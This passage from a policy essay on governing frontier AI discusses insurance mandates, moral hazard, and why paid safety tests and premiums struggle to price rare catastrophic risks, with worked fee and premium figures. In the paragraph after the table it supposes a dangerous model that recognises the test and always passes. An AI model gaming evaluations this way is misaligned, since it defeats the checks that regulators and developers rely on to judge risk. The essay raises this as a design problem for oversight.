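Insurance can also make developers more careless, because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this problem. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, make customers pay part of each loss, monitor them, and refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards. Some have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. But others have set premiums too low in order to win market share, or encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information.

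Trout argues that insurers can do the most to improve safety where companies can't pay for the harm they cause, where competition rewards haste, or where managers are overconfident. They can do less about ordinary product accidents, because customers already punish unsafe products. Frontier AI has all three problems, especially for catastrophic risks, but Trout doesn't expect the insurance market to solve them on its own. Trout proposes a legal mandate that encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, to cover a few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure.

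A single insurer would face no pressure to undercut rivals and could learn from every developer's near misses. If the developers owned it, each would have a financial reason to want the others checked. But together they might prefer lenient standards, particularly if they didn't expect to pay for all the damage. Trout works for an AI underwriting company that could gain from wider use of insurance, although the company didn't fund the research.

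### When the disaster is rare

All these methods work less well for catastrophes that have never happened. Employees and government testers can report dangerous abilities, ignored warnings and failed safeguards, but they can't observe how often such a disaster occurs. Their reports can justify precautions even if the regulator can't work out from them whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million.

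Paid tests do not separate high-risk models from low-risk ones well when failures are rare. Suppose a high-risk model fails one trial in a thousand, a low-risk model never fails, and a model passes if it completes every trial. If passing is worth 100 to the developer, the regulator must charge the following fees to deter a developer that knows its model is high-risk.

| Trials in the test | Chance that a high-risk model passes | Fee needed |
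|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 5 |

The credal mechanism doesn't avoid this. If the rule requires fewer than one failure in a thousand, a provider's stake can grow by only about 0.1% per clean trial, so turning 5 into 100 again takes about 3,000 trials. If a dangerous model recognises the test and always passes, the fee must equal the whole prize, so developers of safe models gain nothing by applying.

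However, the fee only has to remove the developer's expected gain from passing, so it can be much smaller than the damage from a disaster. With an accurate test, a fee of 5 could deter a developer whose model might cause damage of 30,000.

Insurance depends much more on the size of the loss. When a high-risk model caused damage of 30,000 one time in a thousand, its developer preferred safeguards only if it would have to pay at least 6,000 after an accident. An insurer that could pay at most 3,000 would charge a premium of only 3, even if it knew the risk exactly, so the developer would buy the policy and release the model.

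The premium also depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk. An insurer that wrongly put the chance at one in 10,000 would charge 3 for full cover, and could go many years without a claim that revealed the error.
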